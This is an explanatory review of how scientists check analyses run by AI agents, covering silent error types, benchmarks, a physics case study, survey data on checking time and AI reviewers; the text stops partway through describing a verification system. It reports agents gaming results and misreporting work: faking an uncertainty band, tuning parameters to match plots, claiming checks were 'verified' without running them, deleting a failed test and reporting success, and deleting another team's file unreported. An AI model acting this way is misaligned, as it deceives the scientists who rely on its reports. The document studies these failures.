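# Checking scientific analyses performed by AI: methods, errors caught, and the cost in expert time

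## What an AI-run analysis is and where it goes wrong

An AI-run analysis is a scientific data analysis or computation in which an AI agent writes and executes most of the code. An agent here is a language model that can run code, read files and take many steps toward a goal. The scientist supplies a dataset and a question in ordinary language. The agent chooses the files, writes and runs the program, fixes crashes and drafts the result. The scientist then has to decide whether to trust a result from AI-written code that perhaps no person has read.

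*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) turns 16 published microscopy studies into tasks for agents, and one task is a fair example of such a request. A biologist has 27 three-dimensional images of cells and wants to know how many bright protein spots each nucleus contains, for the normal protein and for two mutant versions. The agent gets the images and a short description. It returns a table with one row per nucleus, a summary for each version of the protein, pictures with the detected outlines drawn over the cells, and a closing message that states the finding. These outputs tend to look professional even when the finding is wrong.

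### How each stage goes wrong

An AI agent works through five stages between receiving a request and sending its closing message: loading the data, cleaning and joining it, choosing and fitting a model, computing the quantities of interest, and reporting them. Any stage can produce a silent error, a mistake that yields a plausible result and no error message. The examples below come from actual agent runs.

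Errors in loading data are often mistakes about what each row represents. Some files on DNA methylation, a chemical mark that helps to switch genes on and off, give each site two rows, one for each strand of the DNA. In *EpiBench* (Muralidharan, Baskar and colleagues, 2026), a set of 106 short tasks on gene-regulation data, some agents counted the two rows as separate sites. The file still loads and the program runs, but the mistake changes the coverage figures and the comparisons based on them.

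An agent can lose or multiply rows when it joins tables. An inner join keeps only the rows that have a match in both tables, and *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that used one and lost a whole year of data without any warning. Another agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side but merged them without specifying how to match the entries. This paired every entry in one ranking with every entry in the other and produced a well-formed table of 25 rows.

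The spot-counting task shows how the choice and fitting of a model can go wrong. One agent built a standard pipeline and required a spot to be 15 brightness counts above the background and fill at least 12 voxels (three-dimensional pixels). It set those thresholds once and never compared them with the images. The thresholds excluded the dense clusters that contain most of the spots, so the agent found 1.2 spots per normal nucleus, compared with 36 in the published study. It still ranked the three versions of the protein correctly, so the error would not have affected a biologist who only wanted the ranking.

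A single setting can cause a computing error. In CUT&RUN, a method for mapping where proteins sit on DNA, laboratories add foreign DNA to each sample and use the amount they recover to scale that sample's data. Some agents in EpiBench ran the alignment program in a mode that requires a match along each fragment's entire length. They therefore recovered too little of the foreign DNA, which distorted the scaled values.

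An agent's written report can disagree with the files it delivers. A different agent on the spot-counting task reported quantifying 1,609 nuclei, but its table contains only 266. The published study has 2,062. The 1,609 figure came from a validation step that counted a different intermediate result from the one the agent finally saved. The delivered counts also put one of the mutants above the normal protein, which reverses the biological conclusion. The agent had saved 27 overlay images that would have shown the problem, but it never opened them.

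Yan and colleagues also measured how many failures are silent. They ran DS-STAR, an agent with a built-in loop for verifying its own plans, on 1,054 tasks, most of them from general data science and finance. It scored zero on 580. In 405 of those runs (70%), it delivered a normal-looking wrong answer. It delivered nothing on only 84 tasks. The agent ran on a cheap model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the number of failures is high for late 2026. The split between silent and visible failures probably generalizes better than the count.

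The silent errors fell into five classes: wrong scope or selection of data, wrong transformation, wrong calculation, wrong output, and fabricated or unsupported data. Scope and selection errors were the most common, in 17.6% of delivered answers, followed by transformation errors in 12.4%. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) sorts errors by the stage of the analysis where they occur, from a misread task through wrong variables, wrong methods and misjudged relationships to unsupported conclusions. Stronger models made fewer early errors, and their remaining errors came later in the analysis. If that still holds for the newest models, a reviewer gains little from confirming that the agent opened the right file and more from closely checking the method and the interpretation.

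### Four questions for a reviewer

Someone checking a finished analysis can ask whether the code ran, whether it does what the scientist asked, whether that was the right thing to do, and whether the written claim follows from the output. Each question requires different evidence and often a different person to answer it.

An automated check can usually show whether the code ran, but an agent's own account of this can be misleading. In BIABench, one agent wrote a 211-line program, said the analysis was still running and would continue automatically, and then stopped. No process was running, and the required file never appeared.

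It is harder to see whether the code does what the scientist asked, because code that does something else also runs. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives examples from business data, such as a query that groups by the wrong key, or an explanation that trial accounts are excluded when the query includes them. A biostatistician writing for Boston University had the same problem in the summer of 2026, after building a pipeline with AI tools to pull summary statistics out of published papers. The model's own quality control had missed mismatched paper identifiers, missing results and wrong statistics. The biostatistician read the code and found that the model had misapplied established methods and, without mentioning it, substituted its own approach based on a web search. Nobody on the team could properly review the software engineering, so they spot-checked the output.

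A reviewer needs to know the field to judge whether the analysis was the right one to do. The agents in EpiBench failed mostly on this kind of judgment. They got 68% of the individual answer fields right but only 31% of the complete answers, because one wrong statistic, unit or data layer made the complete answer wrong. In seven of the tasks that Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed by hand, an agent computed the correct result but submitted something else. In four of those seven, the agent's own output contained the correct answer before the agent replaced it with a more familiar default.

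A question often has no single right answer. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) points out that when an agent disagrees with a reference analysis, the agent may have erred, the instructions may have been vague, or the reference may be faulty. For example, *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites an expert audit of SciCode, a collection of scientific programming problems, that found self-contradictory specifications and official answers the auditors could not reproduce.

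An AI's written claims can also misrepresent its analysis. *Beyond the Text* (2026) lists ways in which AI-written papers depart from their own code: results typed into the script instead of computed, synthetic data presented as a real dataset, and reported performance far above what the code achieves when rerun. In the related setting of software development, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2%. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported the conversion as complete.

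### Counting what a reviewer finds

Suppose 10 out of 100 analyses are wrong. A reviewer checks all 100 and flags 15, of which 6 are wrong and 9 are fine.

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis is wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Analysis is right | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

In an example where a reviewer checks 100 analyses and 10 contain an error, the detection rate is the share of those errors that the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds 6, the rate is 60%. A false alarm is a reported error that turns out not to be one. Here the reviewer wrongly flags 9 of the 90 correct analyses, or 10%. An escaped error is one still present when someone uses the result. If the scientist fixes the 6 errors found, 4 escape, and the error rate falls from 10% to 4%.

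More than half of this reviewer's flags are false, and someone has to spend time finding that out. A laboratory can check the 15 flags and find that 6 were justified, but outside an experiment it doesn't know that the true number of errors is 10, so it cannot compute the detection rate. To measure that rate, researchers have to plant errors or use analyses whose errors they already know.

### How reliable agents are in late 2026

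How often AI agents get an analysis wrong depends heavily on the task. Agents now operate scientific software well. On one set of 14 tasks in *OSWorld-Science* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passed all 14 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 12. On the 80 problems of *Unsatz* (2026), where an agent must discover a relationship without being given its general form, GPT-6 Astra solved 48, Fable 5.1 solved 38, and no other agent solved more than 24.

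Reproducing whole papers is harder. In *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), GPT-6 Astra earned 59% of the available credit on average but passed 90% on only 13 of 93 papers. Across agents, scores were above 60% for both modelling and execution but 43% for validation, where an agent has to reproduce and verify the key results. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) tested last summer's models on complete biology studies, and the best model reproduced 48% of the requested outputs closely enough to keep their scientific meaning. All these benchmarks are weighted towards difficult work, so they probably understate how often an agent gets a routine analysis right.

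Agents also cheat, which is different from making mistakes. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, at the high end, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. One agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a file another team was still using and finished without reporting it. These are general computing tasks, so the percentages do not transfer directly to science. They suggest that the choice of model greatly affects this source of bad results, though an agent that never cheats can still make mistakes, such as picking the wrong alignment setting.

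Suppose a newer model gets 2 analyses in a hundred wrong where the older one got 10 wrong, and the same reviewer checks its work in the same way. On average, the reviewer finds 1.2 of the 2 errors and wrongly flags about 10 of the 98 correct results, so roughly eight flags in nine are false. Reading the analyses takes as long as before. The newer model's work contains fewer errors without review (2) than the older model's work does after review (4), so a laboratory that accepts 2 errors in a hundred could stop checking. But a scientist about to rely on a particular result still does not know whether it is one of the 2 that are wrong.

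Wrong results are also hard to spot from the procedure or the time spent. Pan and colleagues scored every run on both its procedure and its result, and the two scores were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.29, falling to 0.09 without the near-total failures). When an expert cell biologist graded the procedure of 20 runs against the same checklist, the grades had no relation to correctness. Where three runs of the same agent on the same task disagreed, the longest was the best in 20 of 70 cases, slightly less often than expected by chance. Past success on a task also does not guarantee success on the next attempt. In *Unsatz*, a repeat run by either of the two leading agents had the same outcome on 78% of the problems.

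To check the analysis, the scientist has to bring in something from outside the run. A known-answer check runs the analysis on a case whose correct result is known. In an independent reimplementation, a second person or agent writes the same analysis from the specification, without seeing the first version, and compares the results. A data contract is a machine-checked list of conditions that a dataset must meet before and after each step. Provenance, the record of which data, code, settings and actions produced a result, lets a reviewer trace a number back to its source. In expert reading, a scientist reads the code and the output. An AI reviewer is another model that does this reading instead.

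All of these take expert time, if only to write the specification or to decide whether a flagged problem is real. In BIABench, the agents typically finished a task in 7 to 32 minutes. If the same work would take a scientist a week, and the scientist needs an hour to become confident in the agent's answer, nearly all of the week is saved. If checking takes four days, most of that saving is lost. The question is how much of the time saved by the agent is lost to checking, and how this varies with the kind of analysis.

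## The view that expert checking leaves most of the speedup intact

One view is that checking uses up only a small part of the time AI saves, provided an expert does it. Checking an answer can take less work than finding it, just as confirming that a number solves an equation takes less work than finding the number. An expert knows conditions that any correct answer in the field must meet. The AI agent can do the long calculation and then test it against those conditions, so the expert only has to choose the tests and read the results.

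The most detailed case for this view comes from Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard. In the last two weeks of December 2025, Schwartz supervised Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through a complete research calculation, which he described in an essay on Anthropic's website in March 2026. The calculation was a derivation tested against simulations, not an analysis of measured data, so it is only a partial guide to checking analyses such as spot counts in microscopy images.

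### A physics paper in two weeks

The C-parameter is a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide at high energy. With three outgoing particles, it cannot exceed 3/4, and higher values require a fourth particle. Physicists call this boundary a Sudakov shoulder. They normally calculate such quantities by adding smaller and smaller corrections, but near the shoulder the corrections become large and the method fails. Physicists then use resummation, which means finding the pattern in the large terms and adding them all up at once. Schwartz wanted Claude to do the resummation for the C-parameter.

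Schwartz gave Claude only text prompts, edited no files and pasted in none of his own calculations. A single prompt asking for the whole paper had failed with every leading model, so the project began with a plan. Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each drafted one, and the merged version had 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude's first pass through the stages took about two and a half hours and had some lapses. For example, it said it was ready for the second stage after doing 7 of the 14 tasks in the first. By the end of the third day it had finished 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. The draft soon looked professional, and its curves matched the simulations.

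Schwartz then read it and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the errors behind the disagreements. It had also faked an uncertainty band, the shaded region that shows how far off a prediction might be. Schwartz had asked for the three standard sources of uncertainty. Claude dropped one that it decided was too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother, which produced a plot that looked just as an expert would hope.

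The revised draft still contained a worse error, in the paper's central formula. This formula splits the prediction into pieces that physicists can calculate separately, and the rest of the paper depends on it. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz did not notice at first, because the formula looked natural, and then needed hours to confirm that it was the problem. Fixing it took one short prompt telling Claude that a particular piece was wrong and to derive a new one from first principles. Claude then corrected the formula and redid the calculations.

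### What the checks cost and what they caught

Schwartz had to tell Claude which checks to run. One was renormalization group invariance, which requires that the final prediction not depend on the arbitrary energy scale used in the calculation. Another was the fixed-order limit, which requires that the new result, expanded as an ordinary series of corrections, reproduce the terms physicists already know. Each check exposed bugs in the equations or the code. Schwartz thinks a student who had never done these checks might take two weeks over each, but Claude took about five minutes.

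Schwartz also had Claude write out every calculation in detail and gave the results to GPT and Gemini. The models caught some of each other's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral. In a few cases all three missed the same terms, and Schwartz found them by going through the calculations personally. Getting the results right took about a week in all.

These checks only help if someone confirms that they really took place. Schwartz put the draft of December 22 online, and it makes an instructive comparison with the finished paper. One ingredient of the calculation is the soft anomalous dimension, a coefficient that controls how the contribution of low-energy radiation changes with the energy scale. The draft, Schwartz (2025), in *Next-to-Leading Logarithmic Resummation*, gives it as

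12C_F + 2β₀

while the finished paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), gives

2(2C_F + C_A) ln 3.

Here C_F and C_A measure how strongly quarks and gluons interact through the strong force, and β₀ describes how that force's strength changes with energy. β₀ depends on the number of quark types and the second formula does not, so the two formulas are not equivalent. Yet both documents report that their value is consistent with the renormalization group.

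Both also report agreement with a 1997 calculation by Catani and Webber and with the simulation program EVENT2. That agreement could be genuine. In the finished paper, the ln 3 terms from the jets of particles and from the low-energy radiation cancel in the coefficient that Catani and Webber calculated, so a match on that coefficient is weak evidence that either piece is right on its own. The reported agreement on renormalization group consistency is harder to excuse. Schwartz reports that Claude often wrote "verified" without checking, and that it produced several "verification" documents with coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper.

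### How large the gain was

Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken three to five months working alone, or one to two years with a second-year graduate student. The claim of a tenfold speedup fits the solo estimate, near the five-month end. The essay also compares two weeks with "the usual year", but that is the pace of a student project, which is partly meant to train the student.

Expert time also differs from calendar time. An appendix to Anthropic's essay *vibe physics* puts human oversight at about 50 to 60 hours. The table compares this with three to five months of unaided work, at 40 hours a week and at 20.

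| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 3–5 months | 2 weeks | 6.5–11 times |
| Expert hours, if full time | 520–870 | 50–60 | 9–17 times |
| Expert hours, if half time | 260–430 | 50–60 | 4–9 times |

The "without AI" column is the weak point because nobody did the calculation by hand. The estimate comes from Schwartz, who did the work and is a prominent optimist about AI. He predicted at a physics conference that March that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years (Chua, 2026, *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*).

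Still, the estimate would have to be very wrong to overturn the conclusion. With 60 hours of oversight, the saving disappears only if Schwartz could have done the whole project unaided in a week and a half of full-time work. If it would have taken 260 hours, the lowest figure in the table, the saving is still 77%. The 50 to 60 hours also include planning, prompting and moving labels on figures, so checking alone took less.

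The choice of problem is harder to correct for. Schwartz picked this one because its methods were established and he was confident he could solve it alone. The physicist Natelson (2026) points out in *AI and the practice of theoretical physics* that Schwartz is "not exactly unbiased" and that the tools work best in well-explored areas. A colleague of Natelson's found them much less effective on poorly understood problems in higher dimensions. A commenter on the post asks how many problems Schwartz tried before finding one that worked.

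The essay gives no such number, but it says that Schwartz now runs four or five ambitious projects at a time and that most of them fail. Suppose one project in five succeeds and each takes 55 hours of oversight. Each success then takes 275 hours, and the speedup over 520 to 870 hours of unaided work falls to between two and three times. This estimate is too pessimistic, because some of the failed projects would also have failed by hand, probably after more work. Still, a scientist should not expect the gain measured on one finished paper to hold for the next problem.

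### When checking is cheap

The view holds only if the expert can recognize a wrong answer, checking takes less time than doing the work by hand, and the expert reads what the agent produced. Other scientists described similar projects during 2026, most of them with newer models, and their accounts cast some doubt on each of these conditions.

Checking is easiest when a correct answer already exists. Innocenti (2026), in *Minimal Absent Words Ten Years Later*, had Claude design and write a program that finds certain short DNA sequences missing from a genome. It took 49 prompts and 4 to 8 hours of Innocenti's time, for work he would expect to take a specialist months. Innocenti had computed these sequences for the human genome on a supercomputer in 2015, and the new program reproduced all 8,377,095,148 of them, with identical counts at each of 7,822 lengths. Such comparisons take little effort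 and can catch very small errors. On the yeast genome, they exposed an error in an older published program whose total was off by one in 40 million.

If "months" means two months of full-time work, the speedup is more than fortyfold. But this is another estimate by the person who did the work. Innocenti also would not have started the project without AI, so the benefit is a valuable program that would otherwise not exist rather than months of saved time.

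Frederix, Hirschi and colleagues (2026), in *pyAmpliCol*, describe a program that calculates how likely particle collisions are to produce given outcomes. OpenAI's Codex wrote all of its roughly half a million lines of code, tests and documentation. They also had something to compare it with, and tested it against their own earlier program, an independent one and exact identities from physics. The main development took about two weeks, although their usage records, which include later optimization and work on the paper, run from early July to early September. They credit independent checks for much of the success, and found that experts still had to supervise the work through many rounds of correction.

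Nobody could read half a million lines of code in two weeks, because at five seconds a line it would take about 700 hours. Frederix and colleagues spent their effort on specifying the problem and checking the numbers, so in their version of this view the expert reads the results rather than the code. By Schwartz's own figures, his project involved 51,248 messages, or about 15 for every minute of oversight, so he cannot have read most of them either. He read the drafts and the calculations.

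Judging an agent by its results can work well. In *From Paper to Program*, Zhou (2026) supervised agents writing programs for quantum physics without inspecting the code to find bugs. One warning sign was a reported energy identical to the exact reference value, which suggests that the program was reporting the reference instead of its own calculation. For one well-documented algorithm, all 16 tested pairings of models, one to write the specification and one to write the code, eventually produced a program that passed the physical benchmarks. For a harder algorithm, described in a five-page paper, 11 of 26 attempts passed. Good benchmarks identified the failures, but each failure still took some of the supervisor's time.

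Results can also look right when the code is wrong. *spectroxide* (2026) describes a cosmology program that Claude wrote while the human authors mostly looked at plots and rarely at the code. Five physics errors passed all the automated tests, and the authors caught all five themselves. One error removed a cooling effect from an equation without visibly changing any output. The authors found it only when they reviewed their manuscript and saw that the equation in the appendix made no sense. They had Claude fix it and asked other AI agents to audit the fix. The agents found nothing, but a human then found a second error in the same part of the program. In the authors' experience, working with AI if anything raises the level of expertise a project needs.

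Some errors also mislead the expert for a long time. In *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026), a physicist and an agent spent 33 of 57 sessions working on a program design that was fundamentally wrong but kept passing local checks. Schwartz lost only hours to the wrong central formula, but he had chosen a problem where he could follow every step.

Checking can take longer than the agent's work and still leave a net saving, because the saving depends on how checking compares with doing the work by hand. The first version of spectroxide took two days, and about three weeks of intensive joint work followed, partly to correct it and partly to add features. In mathematics, *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) describes a counterexample to an open question about the machine-learning algorithm AdaBoost. Finding it with AI took roughly two weeks, and verifying it took over a month of tedious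 review. Wang still considers this far less work than producing the proof from scratch, since the question had been open for nearly 15 years.

Few of these accounts measure that comparison. *AI Agents as a Research Team* (2026), on an analysis of starlight, estimates that the analysis and first draft took less than a week, but acknowledges that it did not measure how long a human team would have needed or how much of the week was active human effort.

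The argument is weakest for ordinary data analysis. The physicists could test their results against exact identities, established programs or published curves, but a biologist with new measurements often has none of these. No law of nature fixes how many DNA sites a methylation file should contain, so no law would reveal that an agent had counted each site twice. To catch the error, the biologist has to know how the file is organized and inspect it. If that means redoing much of the analysis, checking saves little time.

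## The view that checking becomes the limiting step

A second view concerns a scientist's whole week rather than a single project. Agents can produce as many analyses as a laboratory will pay for, but the experts able to judge them have no more hours than before. When agents produce the analyses, the supply of trustworthy results therefore depends on how fast experts can check them.

Suppose an analysis takes a scientist 40 hours by hand. With an agent, the scientist spends one hour on setup and seven on checking, and so finishes five analyses in a 40-hour week instead of one. If a new model removes the hour of setup, the figure rises to 5.7. After that, only quicker checks or more experts would raise it, however fast the agent gets.

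Checking is the limiting step in this example, but the scientist still gets five times as much work done. So the large amount of time Schwartz saved on one physics paper is compatible with this view. The disagreement is about whether checking gets faster as agents improve and what happens to the output that nobody has time to check.

### Why better agents may not shorten the checks

*Verification debt* is the evaluation that researchers put off when AI produces output faster than they can judge it. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that checking takes a long time even when the result is sound. The time needed depends on how new the result is, what evidence is available, how much the researcher knows and what is at stake. A more accurate model does not directly change any of these factors.

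Better models can help with checking, but they can also increase the amount needed, because they produce more material whose parts depend on one another. Suppose a study rests on 20 analyses, each with a 2% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one analysis is wrong is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. That is higher than the risk in a single analysis by an older model with a 10% error rate. Better models also let researchers work in fields they know less well, where they are slower to spot mistakes.

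*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a theoretical analysis according to which human effort stays in proportion to the part of the work that is new, however capable the agents become. If so, experts would still be needed for original analyses even as routine ones took less and less of their attention.

Usage records loosely fit this pattern. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. The records omit checks made outside the chat, such as rerunning code or asking a colleague, so they cannot be used to measure how long checking took.

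### When a check is as hard as the analysis

In particle physics, checking a complex analysis could take as much work as writing it. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, explain that physicists observe a Higgs boson only indirectly, through a small difference between what the detector recorded and what they would expect to see without it. They calculate the expected result using a long chain of simulations, covering the collision, the particles it produces and the detector's response. A mistake in the chain can create a false discovery or hide a real one, and the final plot can look normal either way.

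One of their examples is an AI model that generates simulated detector readings. Each reading may look realistic on its own, but a physicist also needs to know whether the model produces the different kinds in the right proportions. Checking this requires comparing a large set of its readings with a trusted set. The conventional simulator takes 1 to 10 seconds per collision, while AI versions can be a thousand to a hundred thousand times faster. If no trusted set exists, making one of a million collisions with the conventional simulator takes between 12 and 116 days on one processor. The check then depends on the slow program that the AI was meant to replace, though running it takes mostly computing time rather than expert time.

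Grosso and colleagues write mainly about machine-learning models used inside an analysis, but the problem is arguably worse with agents that write the whole analysis. Someone reviewing an agent's search for a new particle has to judge which collisions it kept, how it estimated the background and which uncertainties it included. Making those decisions is much of the work of writing an analysis, so a reviewer who works through every one independently comes close to redoing the analysis, even though the agent has done the coding.

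Physicists can partly avoid this, without revisiting every decision, by planting a signal in simulated data and checking whether the analysis recovers it. But this known-answer check can miss an error in the simulation itself, since the same simulation supplies both the data and the expected answer. A check that takes as much expert time as the original work is therefore best seen as the upper end of the range. It is most likely for an analysis that involves many judgment calls and has no independent answer to compare with.

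### What scientists report

The best-known figures on checking time come from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at MIT. The study combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of over 2,600 specialized scientific models and a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and United Kingdom. Respondents who save time with AI reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average.

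In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that, of the scientists who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking AI outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Spending a quarter of seven saved hours on checking would leave 5.25 hours.

These answers also limit how high or low the average can be. The table is based on the assumption that everyone saves seven hours before checking and spends at most seven hours on checks.

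| Scientists who save time | Share of saved time spent checking | Fewest hours | Most hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | A tenth or less | 0 | 0.7 |
| 43% | Between a tenth and a quarter | 0.7 | 1.75 |
| 46% | More than a quarter | 1.75 | 7 |
| Average | | 1.1 | 4.0 |

By the survey's figures, checking takes an average of between 1.1 and 4 of the seven hours saved, which leaves an average saving of at least three hours. The average would reach 4 hours only if 46% of these scientists lost their entire saving to checking but still reported saving time, so the true figure is probably well below that.

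It is unclear whether checking time has already been subtracted from the seven hours saved. THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) refers to researchers with "net time savings", which could mean that they had subtracted it, or only that AI helped them overall. The figures for checking as a share of saved time suggest that it has not been subtracted. If it has, a scientist who spends a quarter of the original saving on checking first saved 9.3 hours, then spent 2.3 of them checking. Under either reading, some time is still saved.

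A more serious problem is that the figures on checking cover only people who say AI saves them time. A scientist whose checking used up the whole gain would presumably have reported no saving and been left out. Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary, reports that nearly three quarters of respondents save time. If the remaining quarter or so saved nothing, the average across all respondents falls to about five hours. The figures don't show how many of that quarter lost their gain to checking and how many rarely use AI.

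All of these numbers are also the scientists' own estimates. The study recruited respondents through online panels, which Hall notes may have overrepresented frequent AI users. These users probably save more time than their colleagues. Google also sells AI tools to scientists, but that gives it little reason to exaggerate the burden of checking.

Finally, the survey covered every use of AI, not only AI-run analyses. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) cites the study's separate usage data, in which data analysis and modelling made up 42% of scientists' interactions with Gemini. The rest included reading and writing. Checking a summary of a paper differs from checking a statistical model, so an average across both could be far off for either.

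### Checking a computation and testing a hypothesis

Another survey result often cited for this view is that 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved toward later stages, such as experiments and data collection, over the past two years. These answers are mostly about laboratories and give little evidence of whether anyone has time to check an analysis.

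An expert with the code and files can check at a desk whether the agent used the right data and method and calculated correctly. But even a flawless analysis can suggest a false hypothesis, and testing that hypothesis can take new experiments. In the spot-counting task, an expert could confirm the agent's count from the images, but learning why the mutation changes the number of spots would take more laboratory work.

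In an interview in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu uses "verification tax" to cover both reviewing code or proofs in mathematics and computer science and laboratory testing in the health and life sciences. Health and life scientists also reported spending the highest share of their saved time on verification. Some of the time behind the 46% figure is therefore probably laboratory work that would be needed even if a person had made the prediction, so the survey may overstate how long scientists spend looking for errors in AI output.

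Codreanu also expects the tax to persist as models improve, because clinical testing, replication and expert judgment are central to science. Of these, expert judgment bears most directly on checking an analysis. Clinical testing and replication would remain necessary even if agents never made a computing mistake. Similarly, Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validation the most urgent question for science funders, referring to a wave of AI-generated ideas rather than to errors in data analysis.

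Still, a laboratory backlog makes checking computations more valuable. In a hypothetical example from Sina's summary, a group used to propose 10 promising candidates a month and could test 8, so errors in ranking them mattered little. With AI it proposes 100 but can test only 10. It now relies on a computed ranking to choose those 10, and an error in that ranking can waste a month of laboratory work.

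### When output outruns review

Two groups of researchers have described what happens when AI produces more than people can read. *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) describes twelve applied AI researchers trying to write an empirical paper in 100 minutes. They worked in three teams of four and could use Claude, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Copilot. A silent observer sat with each team and recorded what the team did with the AI's output.

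The observers logged 33 interactions with AI. The teams accepted one output unchanged, modified five and rejected none. The observers recorded no decision for the other 27. Two of the three teams independently said they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting". About half an hour in, one team decided not to use AI to design its experiment, the stage where a mistake could not have been undone. In the remaining time, an automated system given the same problem wrote a complete draft with no human help.

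The 27 missing decisions are weaker evidence than they look, because team members may have judged outputs privately, or the observers may have been too busy to write everything down, as Sankaran and Banerjee acknowledge. The study also had no comparison team working without AI, and people with 100 minutes to write a paper would cut corners anyway. The participants' own accounts are more informative. All three teams described difficulty taking in what the AI had produced, partly because they had worked in separate chats and then had to combine the results. When asked what they would change, they wanted to do the stages one after another instead of in parallel, and none wanted a stronger model.

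Gusev and Bernal Neira worked with groups of coding agents over weeks rather than minutes. The researchers gave the agents a topic or a whole field, access to papers and computing tools, and a standing instruction to make correct, useful progress and not stop, but no scientific ideas. In five fields of optimization and physical science, the agents wrote notes, formal proofs and paper-length drafts. For a sixth field, they suggested laboratory experiments that nobody had yet tried.

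Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, which is encouraging, but this supports confidence in the rest only if the checked part was typical. They also suspect that they lack the ability, as well as the time, to judge some of the results. In scientific publishing, reviewers assume that authors have already checked their own work, but here nobody had completed that first check.

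The backlog grew this large partly by choice, because the agents had been told not to stop. A group that started only as many projects as it could review would have no backlog. Even with months of review, using the agents could save a lot of time if people would have needed years to produce the same results by hand. Still, the backlog is evidence against the idea that a hundred times more output means a hundred times more usable science. The work was also theoretical, and reviewing a similar volume of data analyses could take more or less time.

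Formal proofs are the clearest case of checking that can keep up with production. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that in September 2026, OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. It took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and to check it. Mathematicians still had to confirm that the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim, but they did not have to verify each step of the 166-page argument themselves.

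Most data analyses cannot be checked this way, because no formal rule determines whether an agent chose the right threshold or comparison group. Gusev and Bernal Neira tried to reduce the burden by having a fresh agent review every result, but they still expect months of human reading because they do not yet know how far to trust the agents' reviews.

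## The view that most checking should pass to AI reviewers

If experts don't have enough hours to check what agents produce, AI reviewers could do the first round and leave the rest to the expert. For this to work, an AI reviewer has to find enough errors, with few enough false alarms, that an expert using it gets through more work than an expert alone.

The best argument for this third view is how fast AI reviewers have improved. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) describes a project in which AI wrote 1,000 economics papers on the effects of government policies. Paying skilled readers to check them all would have cost too much, so the two economists built a benchmark to measure how well AI models find errors in such papers. About 18 months earlier, the best models had found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best found five in six, and in July OpenAI's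 Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The price of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

The 99% figure applies to papers with one error each, and detection rates fell when a paper contained several. The models' confidence scores were also too unreliable to show which papers a person could safely skip.

AI reviewers also compare well with human ones. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60% on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, compared with 48% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported.

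Those models are now about a year old. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes results from a test of 50 unpublished physics problems that would each typically take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra answered 98% correctly, at under $3 per problem. A model this accurate can check many calculations by redoing them.

### How OSVerify filters results

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, designed a system called OSVerify specifically to save expert time. They had in mind an AI that produces many attempts at a hard problem, few of them right. Discarding a right answer could lose a discovery, and every wrong answer that gets through costs an expert time. OSVerify therefore starts from a cap on the share of valid solutions it may reject, such as 5%, and within that cap rejects as many invalid ones as it can. It works in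 four steps:

1. A language model splits the solution into two consecutive parts, then splits each part again. Counting the whole solution, this gives up to seven pieces to examine.
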